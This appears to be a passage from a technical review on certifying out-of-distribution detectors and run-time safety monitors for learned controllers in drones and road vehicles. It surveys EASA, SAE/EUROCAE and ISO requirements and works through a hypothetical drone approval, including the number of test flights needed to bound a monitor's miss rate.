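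Imrie and colleagues come closest to a full safety case for an agent with their delivery vehicle, but it has no OOD detector, failed verification and never reached the deployment stage. Because an agent generates its own data as it acts, stage 3 of their adaptation of AMLAS produces plans for training and testing instead of fixed datasets, and the error log has to record sequences of states. To assure a detector like PEDM in this way, the verification plan would need to include complete runs with faults.

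## What aviation and road vehicle rules require of such detectors

SMIRK needed no authority's approval because it brakes only a simulated car, but a company that wants to put a learned monitor into an aircraft or a production car has to convince a regulator. As of December 2026, the main European aviation documents on machine learning are drafts or guidance, and the road vehicle standards are voluntary. Both call for a stated ODD and for monitoring in service, but neither specifies a detection rate that an OOD detector must reach. In the United States, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that the field needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

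### Aviation: guidance first, rules later

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its approach to AI in a concept paper, which is non-binding guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under their supervision (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the human user is remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August.

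Aviation engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a trained network. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, EASA uses the declared domain as a substitute, and the applicant shows that an output occurred in conditions the system is meant to handle. This substitute is weakest for inputs like the rain-blurred road sign, which are inside the ODD but out-of-distribution for the model.

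Issue 02 partly addresses that weakness. In it, EASA asks for systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. Suppose a drone's wind limit is 10 metres per second. A reading of 9 passes a range check, but a distribution check could flag it if nearly all the training flights took place in winds below 5. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA doesn't specify tools or processes, so how to build such a check is up to the applicant.

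The rules themselves will come from a separate process. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not responded by September. A second proposal, also unpublished at that point, will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the first proposal would require applicants to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep training and test data independent, and track measurable performance indicators in service. The proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function may be and prohibits learning during operation. A developer could still train WOODS or SAL on recordings from service, but only offline, and would have to document each new version as a change.

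EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Semi-supervised detectors combine elements of supervised and unsupervised learning, so an applicant would probably have to meet the requirements for both.

In a September conference paper, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An OOD detector is an obvious way to do the latter, but the question about validation then applies to the detector as well.

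### The joint industry standard

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE write technical standards that aviation authorities often accept as a way to comply with their rules. Their joint standard for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, about six months later than the target set in 2025.

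*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, limits the first issue to supervised learning that ends before deployment. It also limits the development assurance level to C at most, on a scale from E, for components with no effect on safety, up to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects to have a report on the gaps in June 2027.

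These limits could exclude an agent's policy but allow its monitor. PEDM is trained with the recorded next state as the correct answer, so an applicant could argue that it uses supervised learning, even though the policy it monitors learned from reward. That argument is harder to make for an autoencoder, because its only "label" is the input itself.

The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted error rates. Hodge and colleagues criticise a similar view, which treats a detector's accuracy as a substitute for safety. However, the draft still requires a hazard assessment of the function that the component serves, and an engineer would have to account for missed alarms in that assessment.

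### Road vehicles: hazards without faults

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Ghost braking is one such hazard, since SMIRK's camera and computer can work as designed while the network classifies a cone as a pedestrian. The standard groups scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous or harmless. Manufacturers have to improve the design to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, and test to search for unknown ones. OOD inputs are a likely source of unknown hazardous scenarios.

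Under ISO 21448, the ODD is part of the specification. The manufacturer sets a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, chooses a validation target, such as a distance driven without that behaviour, and monitors vehicles in the field after release. An on-board OOD detector is one possible countermeasure, but the standard doesn't require one. Its requirements concern the vehicle's behaviour, so they apply however a detector or controller was trained.

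ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements specific to AI, including some for datasets, safety analysis, assurance arguments and measures during operation. Its scope statement, in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, counts a trained model in the vehicle as an AI element. A learned OOD detector in a car therefore needs its own safety evidence, like the network it monitors. If the detector runs on a server that analyses fleet recordings, its development is out of scope, though its effect on the car's safety still matters.

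Binding duties come from vehicle approval rules, not from the two ISO documents. EU Regulation 2022/1426, for example, requires a fully automated vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and to respond. That duty doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. A United Nations drafting group is preparing a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle systems. The draft lists reinforcement learning among the relevant techniques, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and Canada has proposed clearer requirements for monitoring in operation.

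| Document | Status in December 2026 | Semi-supervised detectors | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance, not binding | Probably covered | Covered |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Not yet binding | Probably covered | Postponed |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft of a voluntary standard | Only if the training counts as supervised | Postponed |
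| ISO 21448 | Published, voluntary | Covered | Covered |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Covered as AI elements | Covered as AI elements |

### An imagined drone submission

Suppose a company asks EASA to approve a delivery drone. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steers the drone around obstacles, and a monitor like PEDM checks each transition. If the monitor raises an alarm, a conventional autopilot takes over and lands the drone.

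No finished rule covers the company's policy. NPA 2025-07 leaves out both reinforcement learning and Level 3, which would apply if nobody supervised the flight. The draft of Issue 03 covers both but could still change. The company could organise its argument with the version of AMLAS that Imrie and colleagues adapted to reinforcement learning, but it would still need evidence to support that argument.

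| Subject | Evidence the company could have now | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Written limits for wind, rain and load | Proof that training covered combinations of these, and a way to measure each in flight |
| Training | A frozen policy and a record of every simulator setting | A comparison of simulated and real flights |
| False alarms | The monitor's highest score in each of several hundred clean flights | Clean flights from every season, and new ones after each change to the policy |
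| Missed faults | AUROC and delay for simulated faults | The miss rate at the chosen threshold, for each kind and size of fault |
| Fallback | Landings from normal flight | Landings that an alarm triggered while the fault was present |
| Service | Logs of scores and alarms | A check for faults in flights without an alarm |

The missing fallback tests are the most serious gap. A damaged rotor that makes the drone respond strangely to the policy's commands will do the same with the autopilot's. Landing tests with a healthy drone therefore provide little evidence that the autopilot can land a damaged one.

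The draft of Issue 03 suggests collecting some of the evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal service to gather data. The company could let the autopilot fly while the policy and the monitor only record what they would have done. This would reveal false alarms in real weather but, like recordings of a human driver, would miss situations that only the policy would get into.

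### Three thousand flights without a miss

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the drone needs the monitor. Suppose dangerous OOD conditions occur once in 100 flight hours, and the company will tolerate one unhandled case in 100,000 hours. If the fallback always works, the monitor may miss at most one case in 1,000. If the fallback fails once in 500 uses, a monitor with that miss rate leaves about three cases in 1,000 unhandled, three times what the company will tolerate.

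To test the monitor, the company flies n independent flights with an OOD condition in each. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001, this chance falls below 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 flights without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. The company needs about 4,740 flights in total if the monitor misses once, and about 6,300 if it misses twice. The company has to plan for misses before the test starts, because extending a test until the result looks good lowers the confidence.

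A monitor that just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. A monitor with a true miss rate of one in 2,000, half the allowed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 flights without a miss. To have a 90% chance, a monitor would need a miss rate of about one in 28,000.

Waiting for OOD conditions to occur naturally is impractical. If they affect one flight in 1,000, the company would need about three million flights to encounter them 3,000 times. A simulator can produce them quickly, but the result then applies only to simulated faults. A smaller sample of real flights with OOD conditions gives a weaker limit on the miss rate. For example, 60 such flights without a miss show only that the rate is below about 5%.

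The 3,000 flights also have to be independent, because flights with the same damaged rotor are evidence only about that rotor. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because clean flights are plentiful and conformal methods can bound it.

Even a perfect test applies only to the mixture of OOD conditions it used. Suppose the company tests ten kinds of fault equally often, and the monitor misses 0.9% of icing cases but none of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.09%, which meets the requirement. In a winter when icing causes half of all faults, the rate rises to 0.45%. The company would need about 30,000 flights to show a miss rate below one in 1,000 for each kind separately, and those flights would not establish a limit on the miss rate for an eleventh kind.

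### Certifying the monitor instead of the model

Some engineers would avoid much of this work on the learned policy by surrounding it with a simpler, conventional system. A monitor checks a few critical quantities, such as position, speed and tilt, and hands control to a conventional autopilot while recovery is still possible. The Simplex architecture introduced this approach in the 1990s, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes it for aircraft as run-time assurance. Engineers can verify the monitor and the autopilot by established methods, regardless of how the policy works.

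Existing aviation practice gives credit for such designs. Under ARP4754, the main guideline for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts can share a function whose failure would be catastrophic. If one part meets level A, the other may drop to level C, the highest level that the ED-324 draft allows for machine learning. The learned part then needs less evidence, but still some. Similarly, EASA may not require qualification for AI tools that aviation organisations use if someone fully and independently verifies the tools' outputs. For Level 3 systems, the draft of Issue 03 includes an independent oversight system that replaces a watchful person, as mefby explains.

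The opposing argument is that a learned monitor can't be the level A part, because the draft limits it to level C as well. Its miss rate depends on data, just as the policy's performance does. It may also share the policy's gaps, since PEDM learns from flights of the policy it monitors. Adding a second learned monitor to check the first would raise the same questions.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different monitors. Which monitor a developer can use depends mainly on whether the hazard can be expressed as a rule about quantities the drone measures. Leaving the permitted area can be expressed this way, but landing on a pond that looks like a flat roof is much harder to express because the rule would need a reliable way to recognise ponds.

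Even the simple rule depends on conditions staying the same. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, so a conventional monitor that takes control 25 metres from the boundary will keep it inside. If a damaged rotor reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 28 metres and crosses the boundary. The engineers' proof holds only for an undamaged drone.

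A transition-based monitor could help by detecting the weaker response during an earlier manoeuvre and triggering the conventional monitor to take over sooner. If the conventional margin already allowed for the worst rotor damage the company expects, the safety argument wouldn't need to rely on any detection rate for the transition-based monitor, which would be extra protection against worse damage. A false alarm would waste some time and range, provided that taking over early is safe.

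There may be no conventional check for the pond. The company could add a water sensor, restrict landings to surveyed sites, or rely on the learned monitor in its safety argument. Only the last option requires the 3,000 independent trials, which would have to include the kinds of pond, roof and light that the drone will encounter.
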